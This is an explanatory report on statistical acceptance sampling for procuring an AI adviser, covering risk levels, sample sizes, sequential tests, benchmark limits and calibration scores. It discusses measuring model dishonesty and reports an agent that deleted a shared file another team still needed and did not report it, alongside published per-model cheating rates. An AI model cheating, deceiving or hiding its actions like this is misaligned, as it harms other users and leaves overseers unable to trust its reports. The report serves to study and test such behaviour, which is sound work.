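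An adviser that gives one or two dishonest responses in 80 passes if the tester presumes it good and fails if the tester presumes it bad, because 80 questions are too few to prove it either good or bad.

The ambiguity disappears if the parties fix both quality levels and both risks in advance. Klauenberg, Müller and Elster (2021) point out in *Hypothesis-based acceptance sampling for modules F and F1* that the two hypotheses can then be swapped without changing the test, provided that the two risks are equal. If the risks are unequal, the test still doesn't change as long as each party keeps its own risk figure. The numbers then determine who has the burden of proof. A consumer's risk of 1% with a producer's risk of 20% puts most of the burden on the vendor, whichever hypothesis is called the null.

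Truett prefers a producer's risk of 5%, or at most 10%, but reports that many defence tests use 20% to save time or money. At that level, a vendor whose system exactly meets the AQL fails one test in five. Truett recommends telling leadership when a test's producer's risk exceeds 10% and what it would cost to reduce it.

### A contract sentence without the word "null"

Even a rule with two quality levels and two probabilities can be ambiguous. The European Union's Measuring Instruments Directive, which covers products such as water meters and taximeters, calls for a 95% probability of acceptance with "a non-conformity of less than 1%", and a 5% probability with a non-conformity of less than 7%. The wording leaves unclear whether 95% is a minimum or a maximum.

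An official guide from WELMEC, the European body for legal metrology, treats both figures as maximums. A plan may accept at most 95% of lots with 1% defects, and it may accept far fewer. For a very large lot, testing 42 instruments and allowing no defects satisfies this rule, although it rejects 34% of lots with 1% defects. The rule gives an absurd result for small lots. If an inspector checks every instrument in a lot of 100 and allows one defect, a lot with 1% defects always passes. This breaks the 95% limit, even though the inspector judges every such lot correctly.

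Klauenberg and colleagues read the 95% as a minimum. Under that reading, the smallest plan for a very large lot is to test 109 instruments and allow three defects, which gives a producer's risk of 2.4% and a consumer's risk of 4.9%. They propose adding "no less than" before 95% and "no more than" before 5% in the directive, and making clear that the first probability applies to lots with 1% defects or fewer and the second to lots with 7% or more.

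The ministry could adapt their wording as follows:

> The test shall have at least a 95% probability of accepting a model whose dishonesty rate is 1% or less, and at most a 10% probability of accepting a model whose rate is 3% or more.

Either party can check whether a proposed sampling plan satisfies this sentence by reading two points off the plan's OC curve. The sentence gives no guarantee for a model at 2%, so a vendor who wants to be confident of passing should aim for 1%, not slightly under 3%.

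The international recommendation on prepackaged goods, which FAO quotes, provides a precedent. It allows an inspector at most a 0.5% chance of rejecting a lot whose average weight is at least the weight on the label, and at most a 10% chance of accepting a lot that falls short by more than a set amount. This is generous to producers, whose permitted risk is a twentieth of the consumer's. The ministry has no obvious reason to be as generous with a military adviser.

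Klauenberg and colleagues also doubt that one pair of risks can suit every product under the directive. A faulty power meter in a nuclear power plant can do much more damage than a wrongly marked cup in a fast-food restaurant, so they suggest tightening the consumer's risk, the limiting quality level or both where errors could do major damage. For the adviser, this would mean a separate sentence for critical dishonest responses, with a rejectable level far below 3%.

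### Setting the threshold from the costs

Risks of 5% and 10% are conventions, and nothing about an AI adviser makes them correct. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) derives the strength of evidence a buyer needs from the loss each of the two mistakes would cause. In red-team evaluations, testers try to provoke harmful output, but the derivation works for any kind of defect.

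Let L be the cost of accepting a bad model divided by the cost of rejecting a good one. Let O0 be the prior odds that the model is bad, meaning the probability that it is bad divided by the probability that it is good, before the test. After the test, the buyer should accept the model if the expected cost of accepting is no higher than that of rejecting:

P(bad, given the result) × cost of a wrong acceptance ≤ P(good, given the result) × cost of a wrong rejection

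Rearranging this shows that the odds that the model is bad, after the test, must be no higher than 1/L. By Bayes' rule, those odds are O0 multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the test result if the model is bad divided by its probability if the model is good. The buyer should therefore accept if the likelihood ratio is no higher than

tau = 1 / (L × O0)

If the loss from a wrong acceptance is 100 times the loss from a wrong rejection, and the model is as likely to be bad as good before the test, then L = 100, O0 = 1 and tau = 0.01. To justify accepting the model, the test result must be at least 100 times as probable from a good model as from a bad one.

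To turn this into a number of test cases, the buyer has to define "good" and "bad". Kaur takes a harm rate of 1% as bad and assumes that a good model has half that rate, because safety reports often claim a reduction of about 50%. If n cases produce no harmful output, the likelihood ratio is (0.99/0.995)^n. Each clean case lowers the ratio by only about half a per cent, because both models rarely produce harmful output, so it takes 915 clean cases to bring the ratio down to 0.01. The buyer needs 9,204 clean cases if the bad rate is 0.1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

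The figure of 915 depends heavily on the harm rate assumed for the good model. Against a bad model with a 1% rate, the buyer would need 459 clean cases if the good model never did harm and 4,562 if its rate were 0.9%. The prior odds matter less. If a fifth of models are bad, O0 is 0.25 and the buyer needs 639 clean cases. If four fifths are bad, it needs 1,190.

"915 cases with no defects" would be a poor acceptance rule to write into a contract. A model at the good rate of 0.5% would get through 915 cases without a harmful output only about 1% of the time, so the producer's risk would be 99%. Kaur's calculation gives the strength of the evidence if a clean result occurs, not the chance that a good model will produce one.

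Fortunately, the same rule can allow some defects. Kaur shows that in a test of 520 prompts, with rates of 1% and 0.5%, even a single harmful output is evidence for the *safer* model, because a model at 1% would be expected to produce about five. For the ministry's levels of 1% and 3%, a result with k dishonest responses in n has a likelihood ratio of

3^k × (0.97/0.99)^(n − k)

Each dishonest response triples the ratio, and about 54 honest ones cancel that increase. For a fixed number of questions, the acceptance number is the largest k that keeps the ratio at or below tau. The table shows the outcome for a 500-question test at even prior odds.

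| L | Acceptance number | Producer's risk (1% model fails) | Consumer's risk (3% model passes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 3.1% | 6.7% |
| 10 | 7 | 13.2% | 1.7% |
| 100 | 5 | 38.4% | 0.3% |

A higher L rightly moves risk from the buyer to the vendor. But at L = 100 more than a third of good models fail, and a ministry that finds this excessive should recheck the losses it assumed. Suppose a dishonest answer does 50 times as much harm as an ordinary answer does good. Per thousand answers, accepting a 3% model then loses 500 units and rejecting a 1% model forgoes 500, so L is 1. For L to reach 100 with the same two levels, a dishonest answer would have to do about 98 times as much harm. A 1% model would then be worth only about 20 units per thousand answers, barely enough to justify buying it, so 1% would be a strange choice for the good level.

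This comparison assumes that harm grows in proportion to the number of dishonest answers. A ministry might also fear a loss that doesn't, such as a war started by one false answer, which would give it a reason for a high L that the simple formula leaves out. Either way, it should be suspicious of a high L chosen only because it sounds cautious. Uhlig and colleagues make a similar complaint about risk levels in general, that a buyer who thinks only about avoiding risk will often do best by buying nothing, which ignores the product's purpose.

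### The share of accepted models that are bad

The minister will probably want to know the chance that a model which has passed is bad. The consumer's risk alone doesn't give this, but the ministry can work it out from an estimate of how many submitted models are bad. Suppose that every submitted model is either exactly at the AQL or exactly at the RQL, and that a fraction q of them are at the RQL. The share of bad models among those that pass is

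beta × q / (beta × q + (1 − alpha) × (1 − q))

If 20 of 100 submitted models are bad, alpha is 5% and beta is 10%, then 2 of the bad models and 76 of the 80 good ones would pass. Of the 78 accepted models, 2 would be bad, or about 2.6%. Statisticians call this share the Bayesian consumer's risk. The vendor's equivalent, the Bayesian producer's risk, is the share of rejected models that are good.

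| Share of submitted models that are bad | Bad models among those accepted | Good models among those rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 2.6% | 18.2% |
| One half | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Four fifths | 29.6% | 1.4% |

With the same test and the same two risks in the contract, bad models can make up almost none or nearly a third of the models the ministry accepts, depending on which vendors offer them.

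The vendor's risk can also look alarming when it is stated as the share of rejected lots that were good. *Acceptance Sampling Plans Based on Conformance Probability* (Uhlig, Colson and colleagues, 2024) discusses an example that the statistician G. Brush published in 1986, in which this share was 53%. Brush thought the figure should shock people. Three quarters of the lots were good, however, and the plan rejected only 17% of all lots, so rejected good lots made up about 9% of the total. Uhlig, Colson and colleagues think this second share is often a more useful measure of the producer's risk.

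The strongest reason for using Bayesian risks is that they describe the model the ministry has tested. Göb and colleagues call the classical risks useless once an inspection is under way, because they depend on a true defect rate that nobody knows. The classical risks are also the same however narrowly a model passes. In the earlier example of 80 questions and even odds, a pass left a 37% chance that the ministry had the 3% model. That chance is 16% if the model passed with no dishonest responses and 65% if it passed with two, so a model that only just passes is more likely to be bad than good. Göb and colleagues found the same pattern in ISO 2859-1, the international version of MIL-STD-105, where a lot that only just passes a small-sample plan is almost certainly worse than the AQL.

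Bayesian methods can also reduce the amount of testing needed when a vendor has a good record. Evaluators already do the necessary calculations for language models. For instance, *Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Longjohn, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses them to estimate how often models refuse harmful requests.

The two parties to a contract may not share a *prior*, meaning a view of the likely defect rate before the test. Uhlig and colleagues (2024) give an example in which both parties want 95% confidence that an accepted lot has no more than 10% defects. The consumer's prior has an average defect rate of 10%, and the producer's has an average of 3.7%. With priors of the shape the paper uses, the chance that the lot is worse than 10% after n clean items is 0.9^(b + n), where b is 9 for the consumer and 26 for the producer. This falls below 5% when b + n reaches 29,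 so the consumer wants to see 20 clean items and the producer thinks three are enough, a difference of 17 tests due entirely to their priors.

The vendor probably knows more about its own model than the ministry does, but it gains from sounding confident. Uhlig and colleagues think a consumer may reasonably keep its own prior, especially if the producer is unknown and has no inspection records to support its claims. They also note that a producer may not want to reveal its real prior. Göb and colleagues insist that a prior should come from past data or careful interviews with experts, not from guesswork. For a new AI model, the past data may be results from earlier models that were trained differently, and it isn't obvious how far these apply.

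If the ministry's prior comes from all vendors' past submissions, the test is also unfair to a careful vendor, which faces a harder test because its competitors sold bad models. The prior may also become less accurate, since a test that becomes easier to pass will probably attract more bad models.

For these reasons, the contract should state the classical risks, and the ministry should use its prior privately to choose them. Göb and colleagues also regard the two kinds of risk as complementary: classical risks are suited to designing a plan, and Bayesian risks to interpreting its result. Suppose the ministry wants no more than 2% of the models it accepts to be bad, and keeps the producer's risk at 5%. If it believes a fifth of submitted models are bad, it needs a consumer's risk of about 7.8%. If it believes half are bad, it needs about 1.9%. It can put the resulting figure in the contract,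 and the vendor can check the plan against it without agreeing about how many models are bad.

A ministry may not want to test at all if its prior is pessimistic enough. FAO's tables for food inspectors show when this happens. Suppose a lot has 1,000 items, a defect does 100 times as much damage as an item does good, and testing an item costs five times that benefit. A consumer with no earlier results should then reject the lot untested. Testing becomes worthwhile only after the producer has a record of about 50 items without a defect.

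A vendor that is sure of its model can still offer more evidence. In *On the evidence needed to reach agreed action between adversaries*, Lindley and Singpurwalla consider a manufacturer who disagrees with a consumer about quality and offers to carry out an agreed experiment to try to change the consumer's decision. They ask how much experimenting the manufacturer should do. Their later paper, *Adversarial Life Testing* (1993), lets the two parties keep different priors but requires the manufacturer to know the consumer's acceptance criteria. In FAO's version, the producer offers to pay for the testing and chooses the plan that is best for itself, given how the consumer will react to each result. An AI vendor could make the ministry the same offer, but only if the ministry has published its acceptance rule beforehand.

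## Calculating a sampling plan for a dishonesty rate

The ministry and the vendor have agreed that a model with a dishonesty rate of 1% must pass at least 95% of the time, and that a model at 3% must pass at most 10% of the time. The ministry has to find how many questions to ask, n, and how many dishonest responses to allow, c. A large enough test will always satisfy both conditions, so the ministry wants the smallest one that does.

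### The search for n and c

Written as formulas, the two conditions are

1 − P(accept at 1%) ≤ 0.05

P(accept at 3%) ≤ 0.10

where P(accept) is the binomial sum from 0 to c. OriginLab's *Algorithm for Acceptance Sampling Analysis*, a help page for a statistics program, describes the same search but omits the "1 −" from the first condition. Anyone who copied that version would be asking for a plan that accepts good lots less than 5% of the time.

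The tester starts with an acceptance number of c = 0 and raises the number of questions, n, until a model with a 3% dishonesty rate passes no more than 10% of the time. If a model with a 1% rate then fails more than 5% of the time, the tester raises c by one and searches for n again. A larger n wouldn't help, because asking more questions with the same c only makes the 1% model fail more often.

| Dishonest responses allowed | Fewest questions that hold the consumer's risk to 10% | Producer's risk |
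|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76 | 53.4% |
| 1 | 129 | 37.0% |
| 2 | 176 | 25.8% |
| 3 | 221 | 18.2% |
| 4 | 265 | 12.9% |
| 5 | 308 | 9.1% |
| 6 | 349 | 6.4% |
| 7 | 390 | 4.5% |

The search stops at 390 questions with seven dishonest responses allowed. The consumer's risk is then 9.99%, and with 389 questions it would be 10.1%, which is too high. The producer's risk is slightly below its limit, so n could be as high as 399 with c = 7 and still satisfy both conditions.

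Under the definition of a dishonest response proposed earlier, each of the 390 items could need four conversations, one under pressure and three neutral. That makes up to 1,560 conversations, which are easy to run automatically but whose grading would take a lot of work to check.

The number of questions depends mostly on how close together the two quality levels are. If the ministry set the unacceptable rate at 5%, it would need only 132 questions, with three dishonest responses allowed. At 2%, it would need about 1,235, with 18 allowed. Reducing the consumer's risk adds fewer questions. A consumer's risk of 1.9%, which the ministry needed when it believed half of all submitted models were bad, would take about 670 questions, with 11 dishonest responses allowed.

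The first and last rows of the search give the buyer the same protection at 3%, but their OC curves differ everywhere else.

| True dishonesty rate | Passes with n = 390, c = 7 | Passes with n = 76, c = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99.9% | 68.3% |
| 1% | 95.5% | 46.6% |
| 1.5% | 76.6% | 31.7% |
| 2% | 48.0% | 21.5% |
| 2.5% | 24.0% | 14.6% |
| 3% | 10.0% | 9.9% |
| 4% | 1.1% | 4.5% |
| 5% | 0.1% | 2.0% |

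With 390 questions, a model with a 2% dishonesty rate has a roughly even chance of passing. That suits the ministry if 2% is also its break-even rate, as in the earlier example, because the ministry would then gain or lose little by accepting such a model.

### Tests that allow no defects

The plan with 76 questions and no dishonest responses allowed is attractive to a buyer because it takes a fifth of the work, and "we found no lies" is easier to explain to a minister than "we found seven, which is within the limit". But a model at the agreed good level fails it 53% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, a vendor's model would need a dishonesty rate of about 0.07%, 45 times lower than the rate the ministry calls unacceptable.

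Plans of this kind are standard in aerospace. AS9138, issued in 2018, sets requirements for accepting parts by sampling, and the International Aerospace Quality Group (IAQG, 2018) lists Airbus, Boeing, Rolls-Royce and BAE Systems among the companies that contributed to it. *Statistical Product Acceptance Requirements 9138 Questions & Answers* (IAQG, 2017) explains that plans with c = 0 are the default "because many customers require" them. It also gives a more principled reason for departing from the older tables, which are organised around the AQL. The AQL does not measure consumer protection, and the tables' rules for tightening inspection are complicated and can expose the customer to short-term risks.

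Allowing no defects also makes more sense for aircraft parts than for a model, because of what happens after a failure. If the sample contains one bad part, the aerospace policy requires the supplier to keep every bad part in the lot from reaching the customer, usually by sorting the whole lot. A good lot that fails by bad luck therefore ships after some extra inspection. A language model can't be sorted, so when a good one fails by bad luck, its developer either retrains it unnecessarily or loses the sale.

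Critics of zero-defect plans mostly dispute that these plans are stricter. SQC Online's *About Accept-On-Zero (AOZ) Plans* points out that they protect the consumer no better than other plans designed for the same rejectable level. It attributes much of their popularity to firms in industries such as cars and drugs, which fear lawsuits and don't want records showing that they accepted a lot after finding a defect in the sample. It also warns that people take a sample with no defects to mean that the lot has none. Chirico (2018), in *The Paradox of Acceptance Sampling*, argues that the old MIL-STD-105 plans have lower consumer's risks than most AS9138 plans at the defect rates the older plans were designed to stop.

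The ministry's two plans support the critics. At dishonesty rates above 3%, where the buyer most wants protection, the zero-defect plan provides less of it. A model with a 4% rate passes that plan 4.5% of the time, four times as often as it passes the longer test. A small sample can't distinguish well between good and bad models, and setting c to zero only determines which party bears most of the errors.

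The case for such plans depends on how good the supplier is. *When and How to Use Zero Acceptance Number Sampling* (Levinson, 2018) defends them as a way to inspect far less when the supplier is extremely confident in its quality. Chirico replied in a comment under the article that buyers had abandoned this approach in the Second World War, when they were buying 20 million identical items from more than 50 suppliers and thought a zero-defect rule unfair to the small ones. Levinson's condition seems right for an AI purchase too. If the vendor has good evidence that its model lies less than once in a thousand responses, 76 questions may be enough for both sides. A vendor that can promise only a 1% rate should refuse the plan.

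When a buyer needs more than 99% of parts to conform, IAQG also suggests considering plans that measure each part, because a measurement carries more information than a pass or a fail. Measuring a shaft's diameter, for example, shows how far it is from the limit. There is no obvious equivalent for a response that contradicts what the model otherwise asserts, so the ministry can't follow this advice and has to count such responses.

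### What a clean result proves

AI developers often report that a model produced no harmful outputs on some set of prompts. To see what this proves, find the highest defect rate at which such a clean result would still be reasonably likely. A model with defect rate p gives n clean responses in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and taking logarithms gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) = −2.996

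For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the *rule of three*: after n clean cases, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n. With 76 clean cases, the limit is 3.9%. For 90% confidence, the 3 becomes 2.3 and the limit falls to 3.0%, so 76 clean cases hold the ministry's consumer's risk to 10% but not to 5%.

A buyer can solve the same equation for n to find how many clean cases to require. Kaur (July 2026) calls the chance that a bad model gives a clean result "false certification" and calculates how many cases are needed to keep it below 5%.

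| Harm rate to rule out | Clean cases needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 |

These sample sizes are smaller than Kaur's figures for shifting the odds a hundredfold (915 cases at 1%), which also account for the chance that a fairly good model might not give a clean result. They limit only the consumer's risk, so, like every zero-defect plan, they can reject a good model. A model with a harm rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the rate to be ruled out, would still fail the 299-case test a quarter of the time.

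Kaur applied this arithmetic to eight widely used public test suites, which have between 250 and 2,100 prompts each. The table covers five of them. Its last two columns give the chance that a model with the stated harm rate would produce no harmful outputs on the whole suite.

| Suite | Prompts | Upper limit after a clean result (95% confidence) | Clean result from a 1% model | Clean result from a 0.1% model |
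|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 1.19% | 8.1% | 77.9% |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 0.95% | 4.3% | 73.1% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 0.75% | 1.8% | 67.0% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.57% | 0.5% | 59.4% |
| SafetyBench (Chinese subset) | 2,100 | 0.14% | under 0.1% | 12.2% |

Seven of the eight suites are large enough to rule out a 1% rate, but none can rule out 0.1%. Kaur concludes that public benchmarks are adequate for common kinds of harm and far too small for rare, catastrophic ones. A developer whose model produces no harmful outputs on AdvBench can claim a rate below about one in 174 on prompts of that kind, and should state that figure instead of reporting that it saw no harmful outputs.

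The limits apply only to the behavior a suite measures. XSTest's 250 prompts are safe requests that a model might wrongly refuse, so a clean result limits the rate of needless refusals. SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of knowledge about safety. AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT test whether a model will help with harmful requests. The ministry would learn almost nothing about lying from a clean result on any of the five. The limits are also calculated as if the prompts were independent, but many come from shared templates, so the real limits are looser.

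Comparing the rates of two models takes far more data than putting an upper bound on the rate of one. A developer may want to show that a new model causes harm half as often as the old one, say 0.5% of the time instead of 1%. Kaur calculates that the developer would need about 3,679 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. The chance would be 23% with AdvBench and 59% with SafetyBench.

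Readers often can't do even the simpler calculation themselves. In a preliminary review of nine documents published by leading AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with exact counts of both harmful cases and cases tested.

For very rare harms, larger benchmarks soon stop helping. If at most 100,000 cases can be run, even a clean result can't halve the odds that a model is bad once the bad model's rate of harm is below about 0.0014% (assuming a good model has half that rate). Kaur proposes instead making the test better at drawing out the harm. Suppose a campaign of expert attacks gets a harmful output from 90% of bad models and 10% of acceptable ones. Three campaigns that produce no harmful output, each run afresh by a different team, would then reduce the odds that the model is bad by a factor of 729. These percentages are invented for illustration, and finding the real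 ones would require running the campaign on models already known to be bad or acceptable. A hundred linked probes by one expert count as a single trial.

### Deciding sooner with a second sample

A test of fixed size uses as many questions on an obvious case as on a doubtful one. If the first 200 responses contain either no lies or 15, the remaining 190 questions add little. *Double sampling* therefore splits the test in two. If the result of the first sample is very good or very bad, the inspector decides at once. Otherwise, the inspector draws a second sample and decides on the combined count.

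A table published by the University of York gives plans of this kind for risks of 5% and 10%, with a second sample twice the size of the first. The ministry would divide its RQL by its AQL, which gives 3, and choose the plan rated just below that, at 2.98. For the ministry's levels, this plan needs a first sample of about 226 questions. The ministry would accept the adviser if three or fewer responses were dishonest and reject it if 11 or more were. Otherwise, it would ask 452 more questions and accept the adviser if the two samples together contained no more than ten dishonest responses.

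A model with a 1% dishonesty rate passes on the first sample about four times in five, so the average test takes about 313 questions instead of 390. But with a model at 3%, the inspector usually has to draw the second sample, and the average is about 600. Stopping at the eleventh dishonest response avoids many of those questions and doesn't affect the risks, because the result is already certain.

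Simpler versions need quality levels that are much further apart. ISO's *Double sampling plans by attributes with minimal sample sizes* (2017) describes plans that accept if the first sample has no defects and reject if it has two or more. If it has exactly one, the inspector draws a second sample, which must have none. ISO recommends these plans where inspection is expensive and the buyer can tolerate a large ratio between the two levels. In the York table, the plan with this rule needs an RQL 14 times the AQL.

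### Wald's sequential test

The ministry could take the idea to its limit and reconsider after every response. This is called the *sequential probability ratio test*, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War. It uses the likelihood ratio from the last section, the probability of the results so far if the model is bad divided by their probability if it is good. For levels of 1% and 3%, the test works as follows.

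1. Start with a ratio of 1.
2. After each dishonest response, multiply the ratio by 0.03/0.01, which is 3.
3. After each honest response, multiply it by 0.97/0.99, which is about 0.98.
4. Accept the model if the ratio falls to beta/(1 − alpha), which is 0.10/0.95, or about 0.105.
5. Reject the model if the ratio rises to (1 − beta)/alpha, which is 0.90/0.05, or 18.
6. Otherwise, ask another question.

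Auburn University's *Sequential Acceptance Testing* credits the two limits to papers by Wald and G. A. Barnard from 1945 and 1946. The lower limit controls the consumer's risk because any run of results that ends in acceptance is at most 0.105 times as probable from a bad model as from a good one. Good models are accepted about 95% of the time, so bad ones are accepted at most about 0.105 × 95%, or 10%, of the time. The same reasoning at the upper limit gives the producer's risk.

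Testers don't have to calculate the ratio as they go, because they can convert the limits into case numbers beforehand.

| Dishonest responses so far | Accept on reaching case | Reject if the latest one came by case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 111 | – |
| 1 | 166 | – |
| 2 | 220 | – |
| 3 | 275 | 22 |
| 4 | 330 | 77 |
| 5 | 385 | 132 |
| 6 | 440 | 187 |

A model that gives no dishonest responses passes after 111 cases. Each dishonest response delays acceptance by about 55 cases, and a model that gives three in its first 22 responses fails immediately.

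The average number of cases the test needs is the average logarithm of the ratio at the end of the test divided by its average change per case. If the true rate is 1%, each case changes the logarithm by 0.01 × 1.0986 − 0.99 × 0.0204 = −0.0092 on average. The test ends at the lower limit (a logarithm of −2.25) 95% of the time and at the upper limit (2.89) 5% of the time, so the logarithm at the end averages −1.99. Dividing −1.99 by −0.0092 gives about 216 cases. If the true rate is 3%, the same calculation gives about 181. The true averages are slightly higher because the ratio usually overshoots the limit a little.

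So the ministry would save about 45% of its questions on a good model and more than half on an unacceptable one. Models at about 1.8%, which is midway between the two levels for the purposes of this test, take the longest to judge, but even they need only about 290 cases on average. An individual test can still run well past 390 cases, and in principle has no maximum length. A contract should therefore specify when testing stops and what happens if the model is still undecided. Rejecting an undecided model protects the buyer but somewhat raises the producer's risk.

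### Looking early at a fixed test

Suppose the ministry has agreed to the plan with 390 questions and sees the results each day. The first 76 responses contain no lies, which would be enough to pass another valid plan with a 10% consumer's risk. The ministry may be tempted to accept the model without asking the remaining 314 questions.

The 10% applies only if the ministry had chosen the 76-question plan beforehand and would have rejected the model on any other result. If it would have carried on testing instead, a bad model gets several chances to pass. Take the eight plans in the search table above, and suppose the testers check each one as they reach its sample size, accepting the model as soon as it satisfies any of them. Every one of those plans, used alone, passes a 3% model no more than 10% of the time. Used together in this way, they pass it about 26% of the time. (A vendor who can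 resubmit a rejected model gains a similar advantage, which needs its own rules.)

This is a practical problem because developers check results while their evaluations are still running. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a paper about testing explanations of how neural networks work, describes researchers checking after 100, 500 or 1,000 trials and deciding whether to stop. It notes that ordinary confidence intervals are not reliable when used this way. *AdapBench* (2026), on software performance tests, makes the same point about false alarms. Both papers use *anytime-valid* methods, whose error rates hold however often researchers check the results and whenever they stop.

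The betting method behind Li and colleagues' bound on unseen kinds of failure belongs to this family, and it gives the ministry a simple test. To show that the dishonesty rate is below 3%, a tester starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 0.99/0.97 after each honest response, and divides it by 3 after each dishonest one. If the true rate is exactly 3%, the average multiplier is 0.97 × (0.99/0.97) + 0.03 × (1/3) = 1, so the bet is fair, and at any higher rate the tester loses on average. By Ville's inequality, if the true rate is 3% or higher, the chance that the stake ever reaches 10 is at most one in ten. The ministry can therefore check the stake after every response and accept the model once the stake reaches 10, while keeping its consumer's risk at or below 10%.

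The stake is the reciprocal of Wald's ratio. Wald's test accepts when the stake reaches 9.5, and this one accepts when it reaches 10, which takes 113 cases instead of 111 if every response is honest. The two extra cases give the ministry an exact guarantee, whereas Wald's limits are approximate, and the guarantee holds whatever the reason for stopping, including a budget cut. A second bet protects the vendor. Its stake triples after each dishonest response, shrinks by 2% after each honest one, and justifies rejection when it reaches 20.

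Not every anytime-valid bound is this efficient. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* offers a simple one that adds a margin to the observed rate after n cases:

margin = √( ln(2/δₙ) / 2n ), where δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

Here δ is the total chance of error, and the formula allots a small part of it to every n, with the parts adding up to δ. For the ministry's test, with δ = 10%, the margin would not fall to 3% until about 12,400 cases, even if no lies were found. The formula works for any average of results between 0 and 1, including a rate near 50%, where chance variation is greatest, so its margin is no smaller when lies are rare. A buyer told that a test is anytime-valid should still ask how many cases it needs at the rates in the contract.

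Other work from 2026 applies these methods to AI systems. Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, applies a sequential test to one question at a time. The system repeatedly generates and checks answers until it can tell whether the rate of false ones is within a set limit. It answers the user if the rate is within the limit, and abstains if the rate is too high or still unclear. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) lets auditors choose each new test case based on earlier results, which would invalidate an ordinary test. It runs two opposing bets, one against the claim that the model has no serious weakness and one against the auditor's claim that they can find one.

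Its method sometimes reached a conclusion with as few as 20 observations. So few can be enough when a weakness, once found, makes the model fail often, but not for distinguishing a dishonesty rate of 1% from one of 3%. Twenty honest responses in a row are only 1.5 times as probable at the lower rate as at the higher one.

### The plan applied to published cheating rates

The plan can now be tried on real rates. At the start of December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One of the tests measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

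Suppose the ministry counted a run with cheating as a defect, kept its levels of 1% and 3%, and tested each model on 390 independent runs with seven defects allowed. Gray Swan's pages give three of the published rates, and a news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), gives the rate for Claude Fable 5.2. If these rates are the true ones, the models would pass as follows.

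| Model | Developer | Published cheating rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% | 98.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% | 93.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% | 0.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% | about 1 in 11 million |

The plan separates these models well because two of the rates are close to 1% and the other two are above 4%. Gemini 4 Neon would need far fewer than 390 runs, since Wald's test would reject a model with an 8% rate after about 42 runs on average. The 76-run zero-defect plan would do worse with the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, failing it 46% of the time.

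None of this shows that Claude Fable 5.2 would fail the ministry's actual test. Cheating overlaps with dishonesty but isn't the same, since an agent can break a rule openly. Gray Swan's researchers also wrote the scenarios as tests rather than sampling them from ordinary use. The published rate averages 25 scenarios, so each counts for 4% of the total, however often similar tasks come up in practice. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and almost never in the other 24 would score about 4%. Its rate in the ministry's work could be anywhere from close to zero, if staff officers never gave it that kind of task, to close to 100%, if they gave it little else.

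## Testing a calibration threshold

The ministry also wants officers to be able to rely on the adviser's stated confidence. A model is *calibrated* if 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. Let Z be the stated confidence, and let Y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, write the condition as

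E[Y | Z] = Z

Someone drafting the contract will probably set a ceiling on a published calibration score, such as 0.05. Like any acceptance rule, that ceiling has a producer's risk and a consumer's risk, but the number alone isn't enough to determine either one.

### A ceiling on the calibration score

The usual score is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. The tester sorts the answers into bands by stated confidence, finds the gap in each band between the average confidence and the share of answers that are right, and averages the gaps, weighting each band by its number of answers:

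ECE = sum over bands b of (n_b / n) × |average confidence in b − share right in b|

A model that is overconfident by ten percentage points in every band has an ECE of 0.10. Because ECE uses the absolute value of each gap, a chance gap in either direction adds to the score. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) points out that binned scores are never negative, so any chance deviation gives a perfectly calibrated model a positive score. It also finds that this bias grows as the true error shrinks, so it most affects vendors whose models are well calibrated.

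Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 500 answers, all with confidence near 80%, and the tester sorts them into ten bands of 50. The model's score is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands. The share of correct answers in each band has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or about 0.057. A normal deviation averages about 0.8 standard deviations in size, so the expected score is about 0.045. The model fails roughly three tests out of ten because its score exceeds 0.05.

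| Answers per band | Answers in all | Average score of a perfectly calibrated model | Chance that it scores above 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 250 | 0.063 | about 80% |
| 50 | 500 | 0.045 | about 30% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.032 | about 1% |
| 200 | 2,000 | 0.023 | under 0.1% |

The bias shrinks with the square root of the number of answers per band, so halving it takes four times as many answers. It also depends on the number of bands: the same 500 answers would give an average score of about 0.014 in a single band and 0.10 in 50 bands of ten. A contract that sets a ceiling without fixing the bands and the number of answers therefore gives whoever runs the test a lot of influence over the result. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (Futami and Fujisawa, 2024) derives upper limits on the bias and finds the number of bands that minimises it, but using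 that number still leaves each party's risk unstated.

Wide bands have less noise, but they can hide real errors. Suppose half the answers in the 80–90% band have a stated confidence of 82% and are right 92% of the time, and the other half have a stated confidence of 88% and are right 78% of the time. Average confidence and accuracy are both 85%, so the band adds nothing to the score, although every stated confidence is ten points off.

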